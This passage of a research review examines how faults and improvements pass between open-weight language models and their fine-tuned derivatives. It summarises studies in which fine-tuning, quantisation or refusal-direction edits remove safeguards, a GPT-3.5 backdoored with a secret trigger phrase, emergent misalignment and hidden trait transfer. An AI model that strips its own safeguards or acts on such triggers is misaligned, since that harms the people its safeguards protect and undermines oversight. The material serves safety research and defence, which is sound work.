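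Other companies clearly borrowed the next refinement, which Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) described in *YaRN*. It stretches each pair according to how fast the pair rotates. Pairs that complete many turns within the original input length stay unchanged, the slowest get the full stretch, and those in between get a partial stretch. The researchers reported needing a tenth as many training tokens as earlier methods. DeepSeek named YaRN in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, whose input length it extended from 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then to 128,000. OpenAI named YaRN in the model card for gpt-oss.

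These models did not inherit LLaMA's weights. Developers could still apply the method to them because it consists of a formula and a training recipe that work with any model that has rotary embeddings. Meta's competitors could therefore use it as easily as Meta could.

Meta's 2024 code for Llama 3.1 also leaves fast pairs alone, slows the slow ones by a factor of eight and blends the rest. According to a comment in the code, which cites no outside source, Meta chose the values by grid search (trying many combinations). Meta may have adapted YaRN or reached a similar rule independently, so this is at most an unattributed case.

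### Modified versions of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that often refused to discuss subjects sensitive to the Chinese government or repeated official positions on them. Two American companies published derivatives that changed this behavior.

Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, released R1 1776 in February. Its staff worked with experts to identify about 300 censored topics and built a classifier that recognises prompts on them. They then selected 40,000 prompts in several languages from customers who had agreed to this use, and trained R1 on factual answers. People and language models judged whether the new model's answers to more than 1,000 test prompts were evasive. Perplexity reported that the model dealt with the sensitive topics and did about as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning.

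Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 followed in April and was meant to make R1 safer as well as change its political content. Microsoft trained R1 on about 350,000 examples on subjects where people had reported bias, along with 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3, a public dataset from Ai2. According to Microsoft, the model answered most of the questions R1 had blocked and produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1 1776.

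Both companies tested their own work, but other researchers soon found a gap in the testing. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports little censorship in a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 at full precision, but a quantised copy again gave refusals that matched Chinese government positions. A very small change to the weights had restored behaviour that Perplexity thought it had removed. A developer who tests only the full-precision version of a derivative could therefore wrongly conclude that its maker had fixed a fault.

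DeepSeek is not known to have responded to either derivative. It updated R1 in May 2025, and the developer of SpeechMap, a test of how models handle controversial subjects, found the update more restrictive on criticism of the Chinese government than earlier DeepSeek models. DeepSeek would have known about these refusals without outside reports, and it had a legal reason to keep them, since Chinese rules on public generative AI services require content to uphold "core socialist values".

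DeepSeek could in principle have adopted Microsoft's safety training without changing R1's political answers. Microsoft had published the weights under the MIT licence, and the Tulu 3 examples were also public. DeepSeek added safety material to the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, but the journal's news report attributed such additions to peer reviewers' comments.

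### Attempts to make safeguards last

From 2023 on, outside researchers repeatedly showed that fine-tuning can undo a model's safeguards. This weakness comes from how the model learns, so a developer cannot fix it by correcting a template. Other researchers responded with training methods that aim to make safeguards survive tampering.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed one of the best-known methods for making safeguards resist fine-tuning. Their method simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks make less progress, while further training preserves the model's ordinary abilities. They reported that safeguards on a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters could withstand attacks of up to 5,000 training steps (adjustments of the weights).

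Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Both defences could fail when the researchers made modest changes to the original tests, and sometimes a different random starting point was enough. A defence that holds in its inventors' experiments may therefore have been fitted to those experiments.

Casper and colleagues found the same pattern across the field. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams attack these defences, the best last only around several hundred training steps, and ordinary safety training can fail within dozens. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

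Requiring more steps may not be much of a barrier either. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they say it is unclear whether difficulty finding suitable training data would slow an attacker down. They also note that researchers have not yet tested these defences against deliberate attacks that use merging, quantisation or distillation. Downstream developers commonly merge and quantise models, so they may see failures that the inventors of a defence never tested for.

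### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

It may be easier to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model than to remove it later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data that software had filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filter first used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, and in most versions a language model trained for the purpose then checked them.

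The filtered models scored much lower on questions about biological threats, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences tested for comparison. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, but also discarded many harmless documents.

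The filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers put the relevant information in the prompt. A search tool might also supply such information, and the original developer of an open-weight model cannot block the search. Some post-training methods helped prevent models from using such information in the prompt, but fine-tuning removed that protection.

Filtering training data works better for some dangers than for others. In the studies Casper and colleagues reviewed, removing an entire field of science or engineering gave more durable protection, but removing toxic language or text related to refusing harmful requests did not. They say it is unclear whether filtering can limit hacking skills, because defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering would therefore do little for many of the weaknesses downstream developers report, such as a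 model that becomes rude or stops refusing harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning.

*Deep Ignorance* and the review share five authors, including Casper and O'Brien, so the review's favourable view of filtering is not independent. However, the review also reports that OpenAI researchers found an implementation of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. The two results are hard to compare because developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much computation the filtering used. A developer may also learn that a filter has failed only after a long training run, and may then have to restart training.

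### OpenAI's tests before releasing gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous derivatives itself by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). For biology, OpenAI used tasks related to creating threats and gave the model web browsing. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on hacking exercises in an environment where the model could write and run code.

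Wallace and colleagues compared the resulting derivatives with other open-weight models and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. The derivatives performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. The researchers said the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

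OpenAI assumed that someone would remove the refusals and asked how dangerous the model would then be, which addresses tampering more directly than a test of refusals would. If even the strongest derivative is below the threshold, how durable the safeguards are matters less. The conclusion depends on how well OpenAI's researchers imitated a determined attacker, and it covers only two kinds of danger. Better training methods or tools may also make the same weights more dangerous later.

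Outside findings probably influenced OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss before its release, since researchers had been publishing evidence about fine-tuning and safeguards for two years. But this link is inferred from the tests' subject and timing, and it is not clear that any particular outside report led OpenAI to run them. The case is therefore closer to an unattributed change than to an acknowledged one. The tests also were not a response to a reported fault in gpt-oss itself, because the model was not yet public.

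Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Their review mainly covers models released up to 2025, so this may have changed with 2026 releases such as GLM-5.3. They warn that without shared tests, developers may overlook dangerous abilities or add superficial safeguards that look good in an evaluation. Two recent toolkits can run a range of tampering tests, but neither covers all the known methods.

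Testing derivatives that already exist is also expensive. Casper and colleagues call for shared infrastructure that could evaluate thousands of models, perhaps combined with methods for tracing their lineage.

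## Experiments on whether a derivative's weakness is also the original's

When a derivative complies with a dangerous request, the original model may have the same fault, or it may refuse but have safeguards so fragile that almost any further training weakens them. Another possibility is that the downstream developer's data taught the derivative to comply. The derivative's answer looks the same in all three cases, so the original developer needs an experiment to find the cause. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that tests of an original model provide little information about its derivatives, whereas feedback depends on the opposite inference, from the derivative to the original.

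### An invented example with 200 prompts

Suppose a tester gives the same 200 harmful prompts to three models. The original complies with 4 of them. A derivative that a firm has fine-tuned on its customer-service records complies with 46. The third model, a control that the tester makes by fine-tuning the original on harmless data with the same settings and number of steps as the derivative, complies with 38.

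| Source of the failures | Prompts | What the original developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The original's own failures | 4 | Reproduce them on the released weights and correct them in the next model |
| Fragile safeguards | 38 − 4 = 34 | Make the safeguards more durable, or publish advice on safer fine-tuning |
| The derivative's data | 46 − 38 = 8 | Warn downstream developers about this kind of data |

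If the firm reports only that its model failed on 46 prompts, the original developer may blame the firm's data for nearly all of the failures. The control indicates that 34 of them would probably have occurred with harmless data too. Only the firm can correct the data that caused eight of the others.

The subtraction assumes that the three models fail on overlapping sets of prompts. Suppose the derivative fails on eight prompts that the control refuses, and the control fails on none that the derivative refuses. Chance would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. If instead the derivative alone fails on 20 prompts and the control alone on 12, the difference is still eight, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The tester should therefore compare the models prompt by prompt, and preferably train several controls.

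### Harmless fine-tuning

The best-known evidence that safeguards are fragile comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted OpenAI model, on public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers reported the share of answers with the worst score.

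| Training data | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% | not tested | not tested |

For Llama 2 and Alpaca, this is a rise from one instruction to 53. The researchers trained the models on each dataset only once and used the officially recommended settings for Llama 2. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse, so a control trained with different settings from the derivative's could give a misleading result.

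The losses were uneven, with malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning consistently among the weaker categories for both models and all the harmless datasets. Because the pattern recurred across datasets, it is hard to attribute to any one of them. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these categories less well, or that the cause may lie in the pre-training text. They expect that it would help if the original developer strengthened these categories before release.

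Downstream developers can repair only part of the damage themselves. Mixing 250 examples of safe answers into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples, the rate was 22.1%, still about four times the original model's.

These models are now old, and later evidence is less uniform. Han and Takahashi tested public fine-tunes and found losses in some and gains in others. Results also depend on the safety test. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing modified models, reports that when tampering raised a model's score on one measure of harmful answers, scores on three other measures tended to rise too, but the correlations were only 0.54 to 0.71. A firm and an original developer that use different tests may therefore disagree about whether a fault exists.

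### What fine-tuning reveals about the original

A safeguard that fails under fine-tuning may also fail against a clever prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this link in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using models trained to forget biological knowledge with dangerous uses. They applied eight forgetting methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight snapshots per method. Adding one publicly available model gave them 65 models to test.

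They then tried to bring the knowledge back in 11 ways. Five used only prompts, and the other six changed the model's weights or internal activity. One of those six was a short fine-tune on WikiText, a harmless collection of encyclopedia text. They measured success with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 0.25.

One forgetting method, representation rerouting, cut the score from 0.70 to 0.26. The best tampering attack raised it back to 0.66, so most of the knowledge was evidently still in the weights. The best prompt attack raised it only to 0.28, which on its own would suggest that the knowledge was gone. Tampering undid every method that preserved the model's general usefulness, in 16 training steps or fewer. Only the tamper-resistant method by Tamirisa and colleagues mostly withstood the attacks, but its models scored 0.12 on a test of conversation, compared with 0.78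 for the original.

Across the 65 models, the better of two deliberate fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack in 64 cases. It also matched or beat private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, which the models' defenders had not seen, in 60 cases. A downstream developer's report that fine-tuning brings back some dangerous knowledge therefore gives the original developer a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve, but it does not identify a prompt that works.

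Harmless fine-tuning was a weaker attack but a better predictor of which models were vulnerable. Its success correlated with that of the prompt attacks, including the institute's. This is the closest recent check on the 2023 results, though it measured the return of knowledge more than the loss of refusals. It also suggests that the 34 failures in the invented example are relevant to a developer that hosts its model, because a safeguard weakened by ordinary training may also be vulnerable to prompts.

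There is less evidence about refusals. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine publicly available versions of Llama 3, eight of them trained to refuse more reliably. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between the two. All the models in both experiments came from one original, and others may behave differently.

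### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect that Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 and called emergent misalignment. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) includes six derivatives that show this effect. Their makers had fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports.

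The 200-prompt test could miss this fault because it measures answers to harmful requests, and a misaligned model may give harmful answers to harmless requests. If the test detected the fault, the subtraction would attribute it to the derivative's data, since a control trained on harmless text would not show the fault.

The fine-tuning data may not fully explain the bad behaviour. The data contain bad advice about money, but something in the original model must connect such advice with bad behaviour in general. In follow-up work, researchers at OpenAI reported that "persona features" can control the effect. These are patterns of internal activity associated with a kind of character the model can imitate. If the original model already had such a pattern, the narrow data may only have strengthened it.

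An original developer could test whether its own training contributed to a derivative's misalignment by fine-tuning several developers' original models on the same narrow data. If only one model became broadly misaligned, its developer would have a reason to examine how it trained that model. If they all did, the fault would lie in training methods the developers share, and a report to one company would be of limited use.

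### Prompts that work on both models

The original developer can fairly easily test whether its own model shares a derivative's weakness to a jailbreak prompt, because it only has to run the prompt on that model a few times.

An attack that works on both the original and the derivative does not prove that the derivative inherited the fault. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes a prompt that an automated system generated to attack a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The same prompt drew unsafe answers from OPT-125m, a far smaller model with a different architecture. The original developer needs to correct the fault either way, but if unrelated models share it, other companies need the report as well.

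A derivative is more likely to share a weakness with its original than with an unrelated model. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, generated adversarial prompts on several original models and tried them on five fine-tunes of each. Prompts generated on a fine-tune's own original worked significantly better than prompts generated on unrelated models. The researchers could also use the original's internal activity alone to partly predict which prompts would transfer, so some of what makes a prompt transferable is present before fine-tuning.

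But this experiment measured how often the original's weaknesses carry over to the derivative, while the usefulness of feedback depends on how often the derivative's weaknesses exist in the original. These two rates can differ widely. Suppose, as another invented case, that in a large set of prompts 100 defeat the original, 300 defeat the derivative and 60 defeat both. Then 60% of the original's weaknesses carry over to the derivative, but only 20% of the derivative's weaknesses exist in the original. Since fine-tuning often weakens safeguards, a developer that assumed the two rates were equal would overestimate how many of the reports it receives apply to its own model.

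Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that a jailbreak's transfer to a second model depended on how strongly it worked on the first and how similarly the two models represented text internally. Training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts increased transfer. A distilled model may therefore share weaknesses with the model it imitates, even though they share no weights.

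Older experiments give mixed results. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) found that adversarial strings of text transferred inconsistently, and especially poorly to Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, three models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) searched an earlier kind of language model for strings that would disrupt its fine-tunes. After ordinary fine-tuning, these strings worked only slightly better than random ones, because the training had changed the internal representation they exploited. In *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024), models that analyse images inherited weaknesses from their originals, but attacks made with a different architecture did more damage to some of them than attacks made with a matching one.

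Lineage is therefore a reasonable guide to which models to test first. It is a poor substitute for running the prompt.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is a more controlled test of closeness. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any references to the trait from its output and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student often acquired the trait, although the fine-tuning data contained only numbers.

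The effect seemed to require a common starting point, since Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to produce it between different models. They offered a mathematical explanation. If teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs tends to move the student's weights in the same direction the teacher's moved.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied how closely the models were related. They used small models from two research families, Pythia and OLMo, which come in versions with different starting weights or a different order of training data. They counted a run as a transfer if the student gave the favoured animal a higher probability than any control student did.

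| Teacher and student | Runs with transfer | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

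Transfer was much more common and much stronger between closely related models, but even models with different architectures sometimes passed on a preference. The percentages cover many training settings, so they do not estimate how often transfer happens in practice. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models tended to follow long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

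In a second experiment, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the numbers alone. Students of all four degrees of relatedness acquired the preference, and pairs from the same model no longer had a consistent advantage. How much closeness matters thus depends on how the downstream developer trained the derivative.

Subliminal learning adds another possible source of a derivative's faults. Downstream developers often train on text written by another model, and a fault may come from that model even if nobody can see anything wrong with the text. In the 200-prompt example, if a model with weak refusals wrote the control's "harmless" data, the control might pick up the weakness and make the original's safeguards look more fragile than they are. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student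 models can also acquire traits related to the teacher's, so the fault a user notices may differ from the one in the source model.

An original developer that tests a derivative under a different system prompt from the one its maker used may miss the effect and wrongly conclude that the report was mistaken. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. With Qwen's default system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers at the most effective adapter rank. With an empty system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

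Nief and colleagues also found that the effect's strength depended on the adapter's rank, and that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues dispute the second finding because they observed transfer in a small Pythia model after training all its weights. Both results may be correct for the models and settings tested.

A trait can pass through several generations of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to prefer owls, trained a student on numbers the teacher generated, then used that student as the next teacher, for ten generations. Each student began as a fresh copy of the same Qwen model. The starting teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, the first students in 55.6% and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original Qwen model never did in 300 answers. The researchers picked two of their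 three starting teachers because more of those teachers' output would pass the filter, so the rates describe these particular chains. A derivative could still inherit a trait from a model several steps back, even if its maker has never heard of that model.

### Predicting performance from the family tree

Related models also resemble each other in ordinary abilities. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, used this to predict test scores for 2,934 models on Hugging Face. Their method gives each model u a list of numbers m_u and each test question i a list x_i, and estimates the probability of a correct answer as

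σ(m_u · x_i)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The computer adjusts the lists to fit the results already known. The researchers then add a penalty for differences between relatives:

½ Σ A_uv ‖m_u − m_v‖²

A_uv is 1 if one of the two models is a fine-tune or merge of the other, and 0 otherwise. A model with few known results therefore gets a profile similar to those of its relatives.

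On some tasks, this raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance by 7 to 10 percentage points over methods that don't use lineage. As few as ten answered questions per model were enough for nearly the best accuracy. The penalty is the same in both directions, so results from derivatives can in principle improve predictions about the original.

The tests covered skills such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. None of them measured safety, for which relatives are a less reliable guide.

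### Near weights, different behaviour

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in language models depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal activity. A small edit to the weights that targets this direction can remove most refusals while leaving other answers nearly unchanged.

A little training can have a similar effect. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on ten harmful examples, five training steps raised the share of harmful answers from 0.3% to 50%. They did not report how far the weights moved, but so few steps usually move them only slightly.

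A small weight distance is therefore weak evidence that a fault in the derivative also exists in the original. It does rule out long retraining as an explanation, and it makes the two models easier to compare.

### Comparing activations and weights

Tests with harmful prompts can also miss a change. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 to comply with harmful requests only when a secret phrase followed them. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful prompts without the phrase and 63.3% of those with it. A developer that has both the original and modified weights can look for such changes inside the model.

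*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes one method, which works as follows.

1. Run the original and the derivative on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text.
2. Record the internal activity in a middle layer at each of the first five tokens.
3. Subtract the original's activity from the derivative's and average the result over all the texts, separately for each position.
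4. Translate the average difference into words, or add an amplified version of it to the derivative's activity while it writes, and see what subjects come up.

In one case, the researchers asked a derivative for a joke about a barista and a physicist while amplifying its difference from the original model. The derivative wrote about high-growth stocks instead, because its maker had trained it on risky financial advice. The original developer could have discovered this without the training data.

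The researchers tried the method on 33 derivatives of seven original models. They gave the results to a language model acting as an investigator, which could also question each derivative and its original. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as investigators that could only ask questions, and specific details more than 30 times as well. Another language model graded the answers.

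The method works less well when the training data are varied. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, and the researchers suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting to examples on a single subject. They warn that narrow experimental models may not represent broader fine-tunes well. The method may therefore reveal less about many commercial derivatives than about these 33 models.

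A developer can also directly examine the difference in weights between the derivative and the original. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses this difference to reveal hidden abilities and risks without access to the training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) computes directions for particular words from the original model and compares them with a student's adapter to identify traits the student has acquired. This comparison may be especially convenient for derivatives whose makers publish the adapter as a separate file.

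Comparing models' internal activity can reveal a trait that the derivative does not display. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, their tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but the students' internal activity still leaned in the owl-loving teachers' direction on every prompt. The researchers knew which direction to look for because they had calculated it from teachers they had trained, but an original developer investigating an unexplained fault has no such teacher.

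All these comparisons need models with compatible structures, and for a merge they show the changes from several derivatives mixed together. They may miss a fault that both models share, because subtracting one model from the other cancels whatever they have in common. In the invented example, the comparison might explain the eight failures that came from the firm's data, but the developer would have to run the prompts on the original to find its own four.

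## Experiments on carrying a downstream improvement back

Some derivatives do a task better than the original model, and the original developer may want that improvement in its next model. The original developer can copy the downstream developer's training method, use the same data, or take the changed weights.

A Malagasy version of Llama shows what each of these involves. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.0 8B Instruct on 14,600 Malagasy examples from Aya, a public dataset. The recipe was 30,000 training steps of eight examples each, or about 16 passes through the data, at a learning rate of 0.000005. This produced a new set of eight billion weights, which scored 30.8% on a general-knowledge test in Malagasy, compared with 23.1% for the original.

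### Recipe, data and weights

Meta could use the recipe only if someone disclosed it, because nobody can work out the learning rate or the number of passes from the finished weights. The recipe must also suit the developer's training process, but the developer's model does not need weights similar to those of the modified model, as the spread of the formula for longer inputs showed.

Data must also be disclosed, under a licence that allows the original developer to use it. It may have a different effect when the original developer trains on it. Lin and colleagues added Malagasy examples to a finished model, whereas Meta would probably mix them with many other languages and with safety examples, and 14,600 examples could easily have little effect in such a mixture. Data generated by a derivative model could also pass on that model's unwanted traits through subliminal learning, which is strongest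 between models that share starting weights.

An original developer can use a derivative's weights without knowing the training recipe or seeing the training data, as long as the licence permits it. This could matter for a hospital that is not allowed to share patient records but is willing to share a model trained on them, although models can memorise parts of their training data. But the two models must have matching structures, and a given weight must serve roughly the same function in both.

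### Adding a weight difference to a new version

An original developer may already have a newer version of its model by the time it learns of a good derivative. Replacing the new version with the derivative would lose whatever the new version does better. Weight transfer is a four-step attempt to keep both improvements.

1. Subtract the old original's weights from the derivative's.
2. Multiply the difference by a scale λ.
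3. Add the result to the weights of the new version.
4. Test several values of λ on questions set aside for this purpose, and keep the best.

In symbols, with O for the old original, D for the derivative and N for the new version:

N' = N + λ(D − O)

If a model has only two weights, (1.0, 2.0), and a downstream developer fine-tunes them to (1.2, 1.7), the difference is (0.2, −0.3). Meanwhile, the original developer has trained its model further and reached (1.1, 2.1). Adding the whole difference to these newer weights (λ = 1) gives (1.3, 1.8), and adding half of it (λ = 0.5) gives (1.2, 1.95).

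Now suppose the original developer trained the new version from scratch, and it learned the same two things but stored them in the opposite order, as (2.1, 1.1). Adding the difference gives (2.3, 0.8) instead of the (1.8, 1.3) the developer wanted, because each weight receives the change meant for the other.

The swapped model works just as well, because reordering hidden units does not change a network's output as long as the next layer is reordered to match. This property is called permutation symmetry. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives about 10^3498 equivalent orderings for a small network with three layers of 512 units.

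Training starts from random weights, and chance decides which unit performs which function. A fine-tuned model inherits this arrangement from its original, so weight differences between related models apply to corresponding units. Two models trained from separate random starts will almost certainly have different arrangements, even if they behave alike.

### Adding and subtracting fine-tunes of one original

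Carrying an improvement back is easiest when all the models descend from the same original and nobody has released a new version of it. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro et al., 2022) tested adding and subtracting the differences in weights between such models and their original.

One of their experiments resembles what an original developer would do to search a repository for improvements. They fine-tuned T5-base, a Google language model, on four text-classification tasks. They then found 427 compatible derivatives on Hugging Face, tried adding each one's difference in weights from T5-base to their own fine-tunes, and used held-out data to choose the best derivative and how much to scale its difference. Even with 427 candidates, the average score rose only slightly, from 78.1 to 78.6, with gains of 0.2 to 0.8 points on the individual tasks.

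The method did much better with fine-tunes the researchers made themselves. They trained eight copies of CLIP, a model that links images with text, each on a different kind of image, such as satellite photographs or traffic signs. A single model with all eight differences added kept, on average, 91.2% of the accuracy of the separate fine-tunes. The differences were nearly at right angles to one another, which may be why they interfered so little. Ilharco and colleagues found that high learning rates make differences harder to combine, and suspect that this explains some of the uneven results with other people's language models. A downstream developer has no reason to avoid a high learning rate if the fine-tune works well by itself.

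Subtraction gave the result most relevant to safety. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments until a classifier rated 57% of its output as toxic. They then subtracted the change in weights from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic output from 4.8% to 0.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning on polite comments reduced it only to 1.8%. The edited model was slightly worse at predicting encyclopedia text, with a perplexity of 16.9 compared with 16.4 for the original (lower is better).

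So an original developer can use a derivative that behaves badly to try to repair its own model. For instance, it could take a public derivative whose maker had removed the refusals and subtract the difference in weights from its own model, hoping to strengthen its refusals. Ilharco and colleagues did not test this, and GPT-2 had no trained refusals to strengthen. Reducing insults is also a simpler goal than refusing dangerous requests while still answering harmless ones. Anyone who has a model's weights from before and after safety training can also subtract that training in the same way.

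### From one version of a model to the next

Lin and colleagues transferred weight changes between the eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1. They first calculated how Meta's instruction training had changed the weights of one version, by subtracting its base model from its Instruct model, and added those changes to the base model of the other.

| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
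|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base + difference from 3.0 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 80.5 |

Adding the older difference to the newer base model made it follow instructions without further training. The resulting model scored about the same as Llama 3.0 Instruct on competition maths and 20 points below Llama 3.1 Instruct, so the addition transferred roughly what the old training had taught. Adding the newer difference to the older base model raised its competition maths score to 44.7, far above that of Llama 3.0 Instruct. People who have to stay with an old version might therefore be able to get some of the benefit of a newer version's training.

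The difference between a base model and its Instruct version presumably includes Meta's safety training as well. The six tests in this comparison covered knowledge, reasoning, maths and instruction following. None included harmful requests, so we can't tell from them whether refusal behaviour transferred along with the maths ability.

The language experiments are closer to feedback, because Lin and colleagues, not Meta, did the fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, then added the weight changes for each language to Llama 3.1 Instruct.

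| Model | Malagasy | Sinhala | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 Instruct, fine-tuned | 30.8 | 29.0 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 27.6 | 33.0 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct + difference | 32.3 | 32.3 | 43.2 |

Adding the difference raised the Turkish score by 15.5 points and the Malagasy score by 4.7. The Malagasy gain is less impressive than it looks, because the test is multiple choice with four options and guessing scores about 25%. In Sinhala, the new official version already outperformed the old fine-tune, and adding the difference made it slightly worse. An original developer can check for this with little effort by testing the derivative against its new version before trying to combine them.

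Lin and colleagues tested how close two versions of a model have to be for an improvement to carry over. They used five snapshots that Ai2 had published from the middle of training its OLMo 2 7B model, three from the main stage of pre-training and two from a shorter second stage on higher-quality text. They fine-tuned each snapshot on the same 220,000 maths examples and added the resulting changes in weights to the other snapshots. These are the school maths scores for the last snapshot.

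| What the researchers did to the final snapshot | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.5 |
| Added the difference from the middle of stage 2 | 77.1 |
| Added the difference from the end of stage 1 | 70.3 |
| Added the difference from step 600,000 of stage 1 | 17.3 |
| Added the difference from step 300,000 of stage 1 | 19.6 |
| Fine-tuned it directly | 75.5 |

The final snapshot did slightly better with the difference from a nearby snapshot than after its own fine-tuning, but it lost most of its ability at maths with the difference from a distant one. All five snapshots come from a single training run, so their units presumably kept the same positions, and swapped units are unlikely to have caused the loss. A shared starting point is therefore not enough if the original has since trained for a long time. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the two versions are linearly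 connected, meaning that models on the straight line between them also perform well.

How well this works also depends on the model's strength. The weaker early snapshots gained much less from adding one another's differences than from direct fine-tuning. The snapshot at step 600,000, for example, reached at most 26.6 by addition, compared with 50.7 by fine-tuning.

Further training can make up for a bad transfer. The researchers took the difference from step 300,000, added it to the final snapshot, and fine-tuned the result on the maths examples. It scored 78.6, compared with 75.5 from fine-tuning alone. The comparison slightly favours the method because the examples were used twice, once to produce the difference and once afterwards. The method also requires the data, and an original developer that has the data can train on it directly.

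### Realigning separately trained models

If two models hold similar units in different orders, software can try to match them up before adding anything. In the two-weight example, the old original is (1.0, 2.0) and the separately trained version is (2.1, 1.1). Multiply the weights pair by pair and add the products:

as they stand: 1.0 × 2.1 + 2.0 × 1.1 = 4.3

with the new version's weights swapped: 1.0 × 1.1 + 2.0 × 2.1 = 5.3

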